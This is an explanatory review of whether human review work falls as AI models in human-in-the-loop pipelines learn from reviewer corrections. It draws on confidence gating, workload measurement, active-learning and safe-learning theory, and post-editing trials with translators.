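# Does human review work fall as an AI model learns from its reviewers' corrections?

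## How a review pipeline learns from corrections, and how its human workload is measured

In a human-in-the-loop review pipeline, an AI model processes a stream of items and people check some of its outputs. Banks use such pipelines to sort documents, and other companies use them to read invoices or draft customer-service replies. In many pipelines the model learns from the reviewers' corrections, and the organisation expects it to make fewer mistakes and need less checking. Less checking can mean that people review a smaller share of the outputs or that they spend fewer hours reviewing. The share can fall while the hours rise, or the reverse, and either can change for reasons unrelated to learning.

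### One document's path through a pipeline

*HIRA* (Tian, Chen and Queiroz, 2026) describes a system that sorts a bank's trade-finance documents into 80 categories, many of them close in meaning, such as different kinds of invoice. Software first extracts the text of each scanned document. The system then searches a store of labelled documents for the closest matches in wording, meaning and page image. The model's output is a proposed category, the one best supported by those matches.

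The output then goes through a confidence gate, which accepts it automatically if the model's confidence passes a set threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. HIRA has two successive gates. If the leading category takes at least 67.5% of the matching score, the system files the document without human review. If not, a language model on the bank's own machines processes the text alongside the closest retrieved examples and returns a label with a confidence level. The system accepts this label if the confidence is high enough and the label appears among the retrieved examples. All other documents go into a queue for human review.

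The reviewer supplies the right category, and the system stores the document under it, with extra weight if the search had ranked that category badly. The system also counts which categories it confuses and adds words that distinguish them to the language model's later instructions. It should then match the next document of the same type better, and that document may pass the first gate. HIRA applies these updates without retraining, while other pipelines apply corrections only at a scheduled retraining.

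### What the gate needs from a confidence score

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the outputs are right. For example, about 80% of outputs with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Engineers can often fix poor calibration by rescaling the scores. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026), rescaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.089 to 0.033 without changing any predictions.

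A gate needs a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones, and good calibration does not guarantee this. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared eight scores on about 10,700 answers from a small language model, 81% of them correct. A score of 0.81 on every answer would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because the gate would accept either every answer or none. The model's ratings of its own answers looked well calibrated, but no threshold on them yielded a set of accepted answers that was 95% correct. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity had worse calibration but ranked answers much better. With it, the gate could accept 62% of answers at 95% accuracy. Of the answers left for review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of the whole set, so reviewers would spend their time where most of the errors were.

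The gate also determines which corrections the model receives. Active learning means choosing which examples people label, so that a model improves as much as possible for as little labelling. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes one common rule, which is to pick the examples on which the model is least certain. A confidence gate follows that rule as a by-product. This does not always help. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) simulated a reviewer correcting a detector of factory defects, and picking the detector's least certain mistakes first worked no better than picking mistakes at random. A gate also lets confident mistakes through without review, so the model never receives corrections for them.

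### How a correction enters the system, and what it costs

One way to learn from corrections is to retrain the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, did this at Airbnb for a system that suggests replies to customer-support agents. Forty agents recorded which of two drafts they preferred, whether they used it and what information it lacked. This procedure cut the time for an update from three months, with offline annotators, to weeks. To clean the annotations, an automatic filter discarded 14.3% of the examples meant for the search components and 34.5% of those meant for the text generator. Retraining on old and new examples together worked better than retraining on new ones alone. Approval adds further delay. Tian and colleagues report that a governance review in a regulated bank can take weeks even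 for a minor change to the weights, and Abbas and colleagues put the delay in regulated manufacturing at weeks to months.

Adding examples to a searchable memory avoids that wait because the model's weights don't change. HIRA works this way, as does the factory detector, which stores descriptions of small patches of defect-free products and flags any image containing a patch unlike them. When an inspector marks a flagged image as a false alarm, the basic version adds all 784 of the image's patches to the memory. Without a cap, the memory grows with every such correction and searches slow down. In detectors that already had ample examples, the redundant patches also sometimes made correct decisions wrong. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend adding only patches that differ enough from those already stored. Tian and colleagues reduce the weight of entries as they age, because document templates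 change.

Corrections can also change written instructions, either the rules a program follows or the prompt a language model receives. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice system in which a correction rewrites the prompt, which then applies to similar invoices already waiting in the queue. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes maintaining a rule document for auditing liability for damaged goods at the logistics company SF Express. Each round of revision groups the errors by cause, drafts a patch for each group, and keeps the patch only if it does not break cases the rules had got right. Refining the rules by hand took about 70 hours of expert time, whereas an automated version costs $5 to $10 a cycle.

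Testing a proposed rule edit on old cases can reveal errors that reviewers would miss. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) reports an edit in a credit pipeline that would have removed 287 false alarms but made 864 correct decisions wrong. The edit failed a check on held-out cases and was rejected. Anyone working only from visible failures might be tempted to accept such an edit, because reviewers see false alarms but cannot review a flag that the system never raises.

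### Measuring the human share

The review rate is the share of a model's outputs that a person looks at. The correction rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes. It differs from the model's error rate because reviewers miss some errors and change some correct outputs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore recommends separately counting errors that the reviewer corrected, errors that the reviewer accepted, correct outputs that the reviewer needlessly changed, and ambiguous cases that went to someone else. An escaped error is a wrong output that goes through, either because nobody reviewed it or because the reviewer missed the error. The catch rate is the share of reviewed wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects.

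A good gate raises the correction rate among the answers that reviewers see. In the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, a perfect reviewer who checked every answer would change 19% of them. Behind the gate, the same reviewer would see only 38% of the answers and change 43% of those. A rising correction rate is therefore no sign that the model has got worse. The gate also lets some errors through. Even with 95% accuracy among the answers it accepts, about 3 of every 100 answers the model produces are wrong and go unreviewed.

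Review burden is the total time people spend, which is the number of items times the review rate times the minutes per review, plus the time for audits and labelling. Suppose a pipeline handles 10,000 items a week, and people review 20% of them at 2 minutes each. Later it handles 25,000 items a week and people review 8%, but each review takes 3 minutes because only the hard cases remain. Leaving out audits and labelling, weekly review time rises from about 67 hours to 100 hours.

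| | Items a week | Review rate | Items reviewed | Minutes each | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 2 | 67 |
| Later | 25,000 | 8% | 2,000 | 3 | 100 |
| Later, had the rate and minutes stayed the same | 25,000 | 20% | 5,000 | 2 | 167 |

The review rate fell by 60%, but review hours rose by half. Without the lower review rate, the larger volume would have taken 167 hours (last row), so something did save work, but less than the growth in volume added. Escaped errors can rise at the same time. If 1% of the unreviewed outputs are wrong in both periods, the number of escaped errors rises from 80 to 230 a week.

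Each of these terms changes in real pipelines. For minutes per review, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) timed German radiologists whose software tagged some examinations as normal. They spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged examination and 67 on an untagged one. The software tagged 59% of the examinations in the group that used it, so leaving all of those unread would have removed only about 46% of the reading time. Review volume also changes. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after GitHub projects adopted an AI code reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests (proposed code changes) and 14% more comments on each. AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, according to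 GitHub figures in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

The review rate can also stay the same while the work changes. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a system in which staff look at every page, and a confidence gate determines only how thoroughly they check it. On one task, 2,702 pages passed a confidence threshold of 0.99, and 19 of them were wrong. On another, the owners' details reached that confidence on only 0.6% of pages, so nearly every record still got a full review. At SF Express, the accuracy of automated decisions rose from 72.7% to 79.6% on a benchmark of past cases, but auditors continued to review every case.

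Review is often a small part of the job, which limits how much total work any saving can remove. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated the effect of using AI to replace one of the two radiologists who read each Norwegian screening mammogram. Reading time would halve, but total radiologist work would fall by only 4.5%. If the centres then recalled 5.5% of women for further tests instead of 3.2%, the extra assessments would take more time than the AI saved.

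### Rival explanations for a falling review rate

Learning from corrections is one reason a review rate may fall. The operator may also have installed a better base model or loosened the review threshold. Incoming items may have become easier. Reviewers may also be objecting less, which makes a system that counts unchanged outputs as correct more confident but no more accurate.

Changing the threshold alone can greatly change how much work goes to human reviewers. On a public set of scanned documents, Tian and colleagues raised their second gate from 0.90 to 0.95, and the share of documents sent to a human rose from 13% to 24.8%. An operator who made the opposite change would see human review fall by almost half, even if the model had learned nothing. In the invoice system of Gosmar and Zenezini, the thresholds usually sit between 80% and 90%, and operators can adjust them as accuracy patterns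 emerge. The mix of items matters about as much. When Alves and Vermeersch moved to six sets of unfamiliar questions, the share that the gate could accept at 95% accuracy dropped from 62% to 21%, even with a new threshold chosen for those questions. This is an example of distribution shift, a change in the items arriving or in the rules for judging them. A shift towards familiar items would make a pipeline look better by just as much.

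*Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) describes AI agents that map school chapters to the concepts and skills they teach, and pass a chapter to a person when repeated attempts fail automatic checks. The share of runs passed to a person fell from 84.2% of the first 76 to 8.5% of the next 165. The system could turn a reviewer's objection into a standing rule, but nobody used that feature during the period, so learning from corrections explains none of the drop. The developers had changed nine things between the two periods. One was the limit on attempts, which rose from three to six; under the old limit the later rate would have been 26.1%. To test the model upgrade, they re-ran twelve chapters with the older model and everything else fixed, and the older model did no worse. The fall was just as steep among chapters that ran in both periods, so easier chapters do not explain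 it either. That leaves the retry procedure, the prompts and the checks, which the developers did not test separately. One check failed 77.6% of outputs before it was revised and 30.7% afterward.

### What a study needs to tell them apart

A frozen comparison is a copy of the system that gets no corrections and runs on the same items. It controls for easier items, since both copies receive them, and for a better base model if both copies get the upgrade. Tian and colleagues do something close to this for accuracy. They freeze the memory after set numbers of corrections, starting from none, and run every frozen version on the same held-out documents. The system must not have stored these documents. Abbas and colleagues warn that testing on corrected images pushes scores towards perfection through memorisation. It is just as important to test every version on the same items. At SF Express,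 accuracy appeared to fall from 81.1% to 77.3% over successive versions, but the decline disappeared when Zha and colleagues measured all of them on one benchmark.

A study also has to hold constant the standard that decides which cases people review. A fixed confidence threshold prevents that standard from being quietly loosened, but rescaling or retraining the model can change what a confidence of 0.9 means. It is more reliable to fix an error level and measure how much people must review before the remaining errors fall to that rate. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) uses this measure to compare ways of selecting cases for review, for a model that judges whether a change of drugs begins a new line of treatment. To bring the residual error down to 5%, clinicians had to review 44.6% of patients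 under the paper's selection method, 62.2% when the model's stated confidence set the order, and 81.9% in random order.

Both safeguards need an audit sample, a set of items drawn at random for human checking regardless of the model's confidence. Corrections from the ordinary queue cannot reveal mistakes in the answers that the gate accepted without review. Alves and Vermeersch advise checking a fraction of high-confidence answers for this reason, and to give warning of distribution shift. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a project to transcribe historical documents, people checked 60 randomly chosen fields that the system had accepted and found no errors. With a true error rate of nearly 5%, a sample of 60 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. Larger audits estimate the error rate more precisely but add to the review work.

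The available evidence meets these requirements unevenly. Theory can show how many reviews a learning system needs under stated assumptions, but not whether a given workplace satisfies them. Controlled trials with translators and robot operators can isolate the effect of learning on people's time and effort. Replays of recorded streams can test many versions of a system on identical items, but they usually replace the reviewer with stored answers, so they don't capture fatigue or changing standards. A long administrative record, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten years of automatic injury coding, can show whether a reduction in human work lasts, but not which of the many changes over those years caused it. Company reports describe live pipelines, but companies choose what to publish. Zhao and colleagues, for example, report the quality of the drafts and how often staff adopted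 them, but not a review rate. All of this evidence depends on corrections staying accurate and independent as the model improves, so studies of reviewers, and of corrections that the model has influenced, bear on every other result.

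## What theory predicts about the number of reviews a learning system needs

Several results in learning theory describe systems that ask a human for an answer when they are unsure, make few mistakes, and need answers less and less often. Whether the requests eventually stop, keep getting rarer without stopping, or level off depends on each result's assumptions about the items, the reviewers and how serious an error is.

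### Learners that request fewer answers over time

In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Li, Littman and Walsh define a very strict version of the problem. For each item, the learner either predicts an answer or returns "I don't know" and then receives the right answer. A single prediction outside a set tolerance makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen level. The number of "I don't know" responses must also stay below a fixed total, however long the run lasts and whatever order the items arrive in. The true rule must be among the candidate rules the learner starts with. In a review pipeline, this would mean that the model sends the items it is unsure about to reviewers, lets almost no errors through, and stays within a fixed number of reviews over its lifetime.

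Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The learner must predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible guest lists, so a learner that memorises outcomes may need 1,024 answers. But there are only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. A learner that keeps a list of these pairs needs an answer only when the remaining pairs imply different outcomes. Each answer rules out at least one pair, so the learner needs at most 89 answers, and its requests become rare over time.

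Forbidding mistakes can greatly increase the number of answers a learner needs from reviewers. Suppose an item qualifies only if it meets every condition on an unknown list, drawn from 40 possible conditions. A learner that may guess "no" when unsure finds the list after at most 41 mistakes, while one that may not guess can need on the order of a million answers. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies intermediate cases, where a learner is allowed some mistakes and returns "I don't know" less often in exchange. Similarly, an operator who tolerates a few missed errors may need much less review.

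Noise also increases the number of answers a learner needs. Li and colleagues give a bound under which a learner needs 738 answers to estimate a single probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. For rules that add up d weighted features, d exact answers are enough, but with noisy answers the bound rises to roughly d³/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerated error.

Selective sampling relaxes the ban on mistakes. The learner predicts a label for every item and then decides whether to request the true one. In *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni, 2006), the learner requests the label with probability b/(b + margin), where b is a constant and the margin is the item's distance from the boundary between the two classes. It therefore seldom requests labels for clear cases. With the right b, the limit on expected mistakes is the same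 as for a learner that sees every label, for any sequence of items. The paper gives no general limit on the number of requests, but in its experiments on text the learner needed substantially fewer labels.

*Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona, 2009) gives that limit, assuming that a weighted sum of the features determines how likely each label is. The learner requests a label when an item differs too much from those already labelled. Each new label makes similar items more familiar, and the total unfamiliarity of the labelled items can grow only very slowly. To reach accuracy ε with d features, the learner needs about d/ε² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 labels, whereas d³/ε⁴ is on the order of 10 billion.

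Collecting all the labels at the start would not give the same guarantee, because the early items might be uninformative. This kind of rule can request more labels than necessary. In a test on 10,000 artificial items, the learner's largest error stayed below the theoretical maximum, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call their algorithm "dramatically underconfident".

All these learners take items as they come, but a robot or software agent partly determines what it faces next, since each action changes the situation. A system that has learned to drive by copying an expert may drift towards the kerb and have no example of how to recover, because the expert never drifted. If such a system errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, its extra mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, T²ε is 100, or one mistake per step.

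*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses this with a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. Extra mistakes then grow in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover quickly from the learner's errors. This is a reason to expect corrections of a system's own outputs to help more than further examples of expert work. But DAgger doesn't limit the number of labels the expert must provide. In its basic form, the expert labels every situation the learner visits, and the expert's share of control declines only because the designer schedules it to.

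*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) combines the two approaches. Its imitator chooses when to query an expert whose answers are noisy, and the paper proves upper limits on both the number of mistakes and the number of queries. Both limits depend on how often the best possible policy would reach situations where no action is clearly best.

### Asking for help when errors are irreversible, and when they are cheap

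AI safety researchers have extended this theory to systems that get no second attempt. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that gradually takes over from a human demonstrator. The imitator keeps a set of models of the demonstrator's behavior and discards those that become too improbable. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it, and otherwise lets the human decide. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the lowest values are 0.7 and 0.1. These add up to 0.8, so the human decides with probability 0.2. The human decides more often when the models disagree more.

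Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubes of these query probabilities have a finite expected sum, even over an endless run. Queries must therefore become rarer, but their total number can still grow without limit. For example, this would happen if the query probability at step t were t^(-0.4), which satisfies the theorem.

They also simulate a travel agency in which the imitator learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator needed about 487 human decisions in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three-eighths of the steps, so the human made about 4% of the recommendations. The theorem's guarantee is far weaker, because its upper limit on the sum of cubes is above 10^42 with the simulation's settings.

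Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model a learner whose every action carries some chance of irreparable harm. The learner can query a mentor, who shows what they would do. The paper first proves that if the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern, a learner whose query rate falls to zero is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections, where the right action in one gives no information about the right action in another. A learner that makes too few queries never learns the right action for most sections and has to guess.

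With the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, both the query rate and the risk added to the mentor's own go to zero as the run gets longer. This result assumes that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for an ordinary online learner to learn, and that an action that is safe for one input is probably safe for similar ones. The algorithm follows its current estimate of the mentor's behaviour, but queries the mentor about inputs far from any comparable labelled example, and also at random.

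The guaranteed decline is very slow, however. If n numbers describe each input, the total number of queries over T steps is at most about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the query rate is at most about T^(-1/(4n+2)). For this limit on the rate to halve, the run must be 64 times as long with n = 1 and 1,024 times as long with n = 2. Real systems may need fewer queries, because this is an upper limit. In long runs, the limit's largest term comes from the random queries, which serve the same purpose as an audit sample.

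*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to systems whose actions permanently change what they face later. Earlier guarantees covered a finite number of situations, so a system could eventually ask the mentor about every one. The new proof allows an unlimited number, and both the rate of queries to the mentor and the system's average shortfall from the mentor's performance still go to zero.

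In many review pipelines, people can repair most errors afterwards. Paul Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* deals with situations like this, where no small group of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long period counts. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. Christiano argues that continued training can keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a model that does what people want, to the order of ρk√T, so the average loss per decision falls as 1/√T. When the incoming items change, the system performs badly until it adapts, but with low stakes this does little harm. The limit on total loss is proportional to k as well as ρ, so a company that moves from quarterly to monthly retraining cuts it by two-thirds.

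The mathematical guarantee behind this argument covers only convex loss functions, which have no false minima for training to get stuck in. Neural networks lack that property, though Christiano expects them to behave similarly but offers no proof. The argument also limits losses but not the number of reviews. In a review pipeline, people have to keep judging outputs to supply data for retraining.

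### What happens if the human answer is wrong

All these results assume that the human answer is right, or at least right on average. In the bar example, a single false report that no fight broke out could eliminate the true pair. The learner might then continue until the remaining pairs agreed, and predict wrongly from then on without requesting another answer. Random errors do less damage because further answers average them out. Li and colleagues calculate how many extra questions this takes.

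Reviewers' consistent errors do not average out. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues describe converges on whatever the demonstrator does, including its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues judge their learner by comparing it with its mentor, so a careless mentor produces a careless learner that still passes. Christiano's argument begins by assuming a perfect measure of how good each output is. He adds that if people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, many small steps can lead to a very bad outcome even when no single decision matters much.

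The number of questions would fall much the same way with a reviewer who made consistent mistakes as with a perfect one. A falling review rate is therefore no evidence that the corrections were right. This matters because reviewers who see the model's output before answering may repeat its errors.

A related assumption is that the system's candidate rules include the one the human follows. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption a main weakness of their results because no computer model of a person is exact.

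### Why each halving of the review rate takes longer

These theorems cover worst cases, and none of them gives a timetable for an ordinary pipeline. A simple model with invented numbers can at least show the shape to expect. Suppose that after n useful corrections the review rate is

q = c·n^(-a)

where c sets the level of the curve and a its steepness. The pipeline handles N items a week, and each review yields one useful correction. Corrections then arrive at a rate of N·q a week, so a lower review rate slows down the learning that produced it. Over time t, the number of corrections grows as t^(1/(1+a)) and the review rate falls as t^(-a/(1+a)).

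With a = 0.5, the review rate falls as the cube root of time, so it halves each time the elapsed time grows eightfold. For example, with 10,000 items a week and c = 2, the review rate is 6.4% after one week, 3.2% after eight weeks and 1.6% after 64. If people kept reviewing every item to speed up the learning, the model's need for review would halve each time the elapsed time grew fourfold, but they would save no review work in the meantime.

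In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) shows one way such a curve can arise. He analyses a system that memorises the label of each type of item and makes mistakes only on types it has not seen. In many collections, a few types are very common and most are rare. If the frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to i^(-(1+α)), the error rate after t items falls as t^(-α/(1+α)). This exponent matches the one in the illustration, with α in place of a, because a memorising system needs a person only for new types, which are exactly the items it gets wrong.

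Hutter's error rate falls differently for other mixes of items. It falls exponentially when there is a fixed number of equally common types, so review would soon almost end, but slowly when there is a long tail of rare types. In the first 20,469 words of the book he used as an example, more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. If the types of items in a pipeline are like that, most corrections to a memorising system never prevent a later review.

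### What distribution shift and growth do to the review rate

Corrections also lose value as the items or the rules change. Let them lose it at a rate of d = 0.02 a week, so that a correction is worth half as much after about 35 weeks. The stock of useful corrections stops growing when new ones only replace what the old ones have lost:

N·c·n^(-a) = d·n

With N = 10,000, c = 2 and a = 0.5, the stock settles at 10,000 and the review rate at 2%. People then review 200 items a week indefinitely, just to keep the system as good as it is.

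| Weeks since the start | Review rate without shift | Review rate with shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 512 | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The two columns are nearly the same for the first two months, so a short pilot cannot show where the review rate will settle. That requires a long record, such as the injury-coding one. Faster shift makes the rate settle at a higher level, but the increase is less than proportional: shift that is eight times as fast doubles the level to 4%.

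Formal theory supports the same conclusion. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) analyses a learner that starts over on each block of items because the correct rule keeps changing. The paper gives an upper bound on the number of labels the learner requests in each block, so its bound on the total grows as long as items keep arriving.

More items mean more corrections to learn from, so the review rate falls as volume grows. In the model, the settled review rate falls as N^(-1/3), where N is the number of items per week, but the number of reviews rises as N^(2/3). If volume grows from 10,000 to 80,000 items a week, the review rate halves from 2% to 1%, but the number of reviews quadruples from 200 to 800 a week.

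A better base model would lower c. If c halves, the settled review rate drops from 2% to about 1.3%, even though each correction contributes no more than before. But reviewers often just confirm an output, which may teach the system little. If only half of the reviews yield a useful correction, the rate settles at 2.5% instead of 2%.

### How steep real learning curves are

A value of 0.5 for a is probably optimistic. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on growing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Errors followed power laws, but the exponents were usually between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. The exponent for German-to-English translation was about 0.128.

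Small differences in the exponent have large effects, as the table shows for the same invented pipeline.

| Steepness a | Time needed to halve the review rate, without shift | Settled review rate, with shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 times as long | 2% |
| 0.35 | about 14 times as long | 5.6% |
| 0.128 | about 450 times as long | 42% |

The last column uses c = 2 throughout, which would not hold in a real system, so the contrast between the rows matters more than the percentages. Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. In the illustration, that would change c but not a.

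These exponents are only a rough guide to review rates because they describe errors after training on randomly sampled data, whereas a confidence gate selects which items people correct. Selection can help a great deal. In the setting of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, if every item is far from the boundary, the learner's average excess error falls exponentially with the number of labels. But Abbas and colleagues showed in a factory-defect simulation that selection does not always help.

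### Items on which experts disagree

Experts disagree about the right answer to some items, and more corrections will not change that. Suppose that 3% of items are like this and that experts split 60 to 40 on each. Even a model that had learned everything it could would match a randomly chosen expert on these items only 60% of the time. A well-calibrated gate with a threshold of 95% would never accept the model's answers to them, so the review rate could not fall below 3%. The learning curves of Hutter and of Hestness and colleagues include a similar floor, an error that remains however much data the system receives.

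How much review work disputed items cause depends on how the system selects items for labelling. A disputed item stays close to the boundary between classes, so a rule based on the margin keeps selecting it. The rule in *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling* depends on how unfamiliar an item is, so it stops selecting an item once people have labelled enough similar ones. A gate based only on confidence doesn't distinguish between unfamiliar items, whose labels improve the system, and disputed items, where one more label mostly records one expert's opinion.

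An organisation can stop reviewing disputed items by accepting the majority answer automatically. In the example, a randomly chosen expert would then object to 40% of those outputs, or 1.2% of all outputs. The organisation can also rewrite the rules so that experts agree. That would lower the floor, but the reduction would come from people clarifying the rules rather than from the model's learning.

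### Audits

Auditing the automatically accepted outputs also requires a minimum number of reviews. If a proportion p of these outputs are wrong, the chance that m random checks find no errors is (1-p)^m, which drops to 5% when m is about 3/p. An organisation that finds no errors therefore needs about 300 checks to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If the checks find one error, the number needed rises to about 4.7/p. If auditors catch only 80% of errors, the 3,000 checks needed when none are found become 3,750.

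These numbers do not depend on how good the model is, so even a system that had stopped making mistakes would need just as many checks to prove it. The organisation also has to repeat the checks because of distribution shift. In the illustrative pipeline, a 3,000-item audit every four weeks would add 750 checks a week to the 200 reviews from the gate, so most of the human work would go into confirming correct outputs.

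If the organisation cares only about the error rate, 3,000 checks become a smaller share of its outputs as volume grows. But it may care about the number of people or payments affected. To show that no more than 100 wrong outputs escape each month, it has to check about 3% of that month's accepted outputs, whether it handles 40,000 items or 4 million.

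## Controlled trials with translators and robot operators

The learning curves in the previous section start from an assumption about how much each correction improves later outputs. A controlled trial can measure that improvement by comparing a system that learns from corrections with one that does not. Researchers have run such trials with translators. Trials with robot operators are similar, but most compare one learning method with another.

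### Translators and a system that learns from their edits

Translators often correct a machine's draft, which they call post-editing. Karimova, Simianer and Riezler (2017), in *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits*, asked 29 master's students at Heidelberg University to post-edit German drafts of English patent titles and abstracts. One version of the system updated its weights after every corrected sentence, while a frozen version served as the comparison. Both versions translated the same 2,209 sentences, and different students edited the two drafts of each document, so nobody edited the same text twice. The trial ran for eight sessions of 60 to 90 minutes over five days and produced about 4,500 edited sentences.

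Karimova and colleagues measured effort in several ways. The edit rate is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions, replacements and moves that would turn the draft into the student's version, per 100 words. They also counted keystrokes and mouse clicks to measure physical work. Time, measured per character of the final text, also covers reading, thinking and looking things up. Only time counts directly toward the review burden.

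| Measure | Static system (first day) | Change with the learning system | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits per 100 words | 35.5 | −5.0 | −14% |
| Keystrokes and clicks per sentence | 73 | −12 | −17% |
| Seconds per character | 0.81 | −0.03 | −4% |

The drops in edits and keystrokes were statistically significant, but the drop in time was not. Given its standard error, the time estimate is consistent with anything from a decrease of about 10% to an increase of about 3%.

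One likely reason is that typing is a small part of the job. With the static system, students made roughly one keystroke or click for every two characters of text. If each took a quarter of a second, typing accounted for about 0.13 of the 0.81 seconds spent per character, and the reduction in keystrokes from learning would have saved only about 2% of the total time. The students still had to read every source sentence and check every draft.

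With practice, the students took 0.24 seconds (29%) less per character by the fifth day than on the first, about eight times the estimated effect of the learning system. Without a static version running alongside, this speed-up could have been mistaken for an effect of the learning system. Practice may also have hidden a real saving, because the two students who edited a document often did so at different points in the week. Karimova and colleagues point out that sentences with fewer edits also took less time, but they do not claim that one causes the other, and easy sentences need fewer edits and less time whether or not the system learns.

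The system could pick up vocabulary from a single correction. In one of the paper's examples, a patent on a cutting device, it first translated "blades" with a German word that also means shovels. A student corrected this, and in the next sentence the system used the word for knife blades. The benefit varied considerably between people. Among six students whose results the paper lists, the gain in overlap between draft and final text ranged from 3 to 15 points.

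*Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar trial with three professional translators, who had four years' experience on average. Each edited Spanish drafts of two 150-sentence English texts about medical equipment, one drafted by a static system and the other by a system that learned after every sentence. The translators did not know which system was which, but all three guessed correctly afterwards.

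The edit rate fell from 39.5 to 34.2 on the first text and from 38.4 to 34.2 on the second. Time per sentence fell by 7.5 seconds on the first text but only 0.7 seconds on the second. This difference may be due more to the translators than to the texts.

| | Static system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| First text | 37.9 seconds (translators 1 and 3) | 30.4 seconds (translator 2) |
| Second text | 45.8 seconds (translator 2) | 45.1 seconds (translators 1 and 3) |

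Only translator 2 used the learning system on the first text. If translator 2's personal speed advantage over the other translators was the same on both texts, it was 3.4 seconds a sentence, and the system's learning saved 4.1 seconds a sentence, or about 10%. With only three translators, the estimated saving could easily be too high or too low.

Another reason for caution is that the time saving looked largest on the first text, where Domingo and colleagues saw no clear sign of learning because the drafts from both systems improved at a similar pace. On the second text, the static system's drafts got worse towards the end but the learning system's did not, and the difference was visible from about the thirtieth sentence.

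Learning from corrections may reduce editing more on longer texts. In a simulation that used existing translations in place of a person's edits, learning lowered the edit rate by 10.4 points on a text of 1,500 sentences, compared with 5.5 and 1.1 points on the two short texts.

In both trials, people still read every sentence, so the review rate stayed at 100%. Neither system had a confidence gate. Learning reduced reviewers' edits by 12% to 14% and may have reduced the time each review took.

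### Language models that learn from users

Users already correct the emails and code that language models draft, which makes their edits an attractive source of training data. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three ways to use them. A model can learn to imitate the edited text, to prefer it to the original draft, or to avoid drafts that would need heavy editing. Which works best depends partly on the user. For example, if people fix only the worst faults, a model that imitates their edited text will also learn the faults they leave in.

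Misra and colleagues therefore train several models by different methods and then favour whichever has needed the least editing so far. This combination did better than methods that use only one kind of feedback. However, the experiments used simulated users and measured the amount of editing rather than the time it would take.

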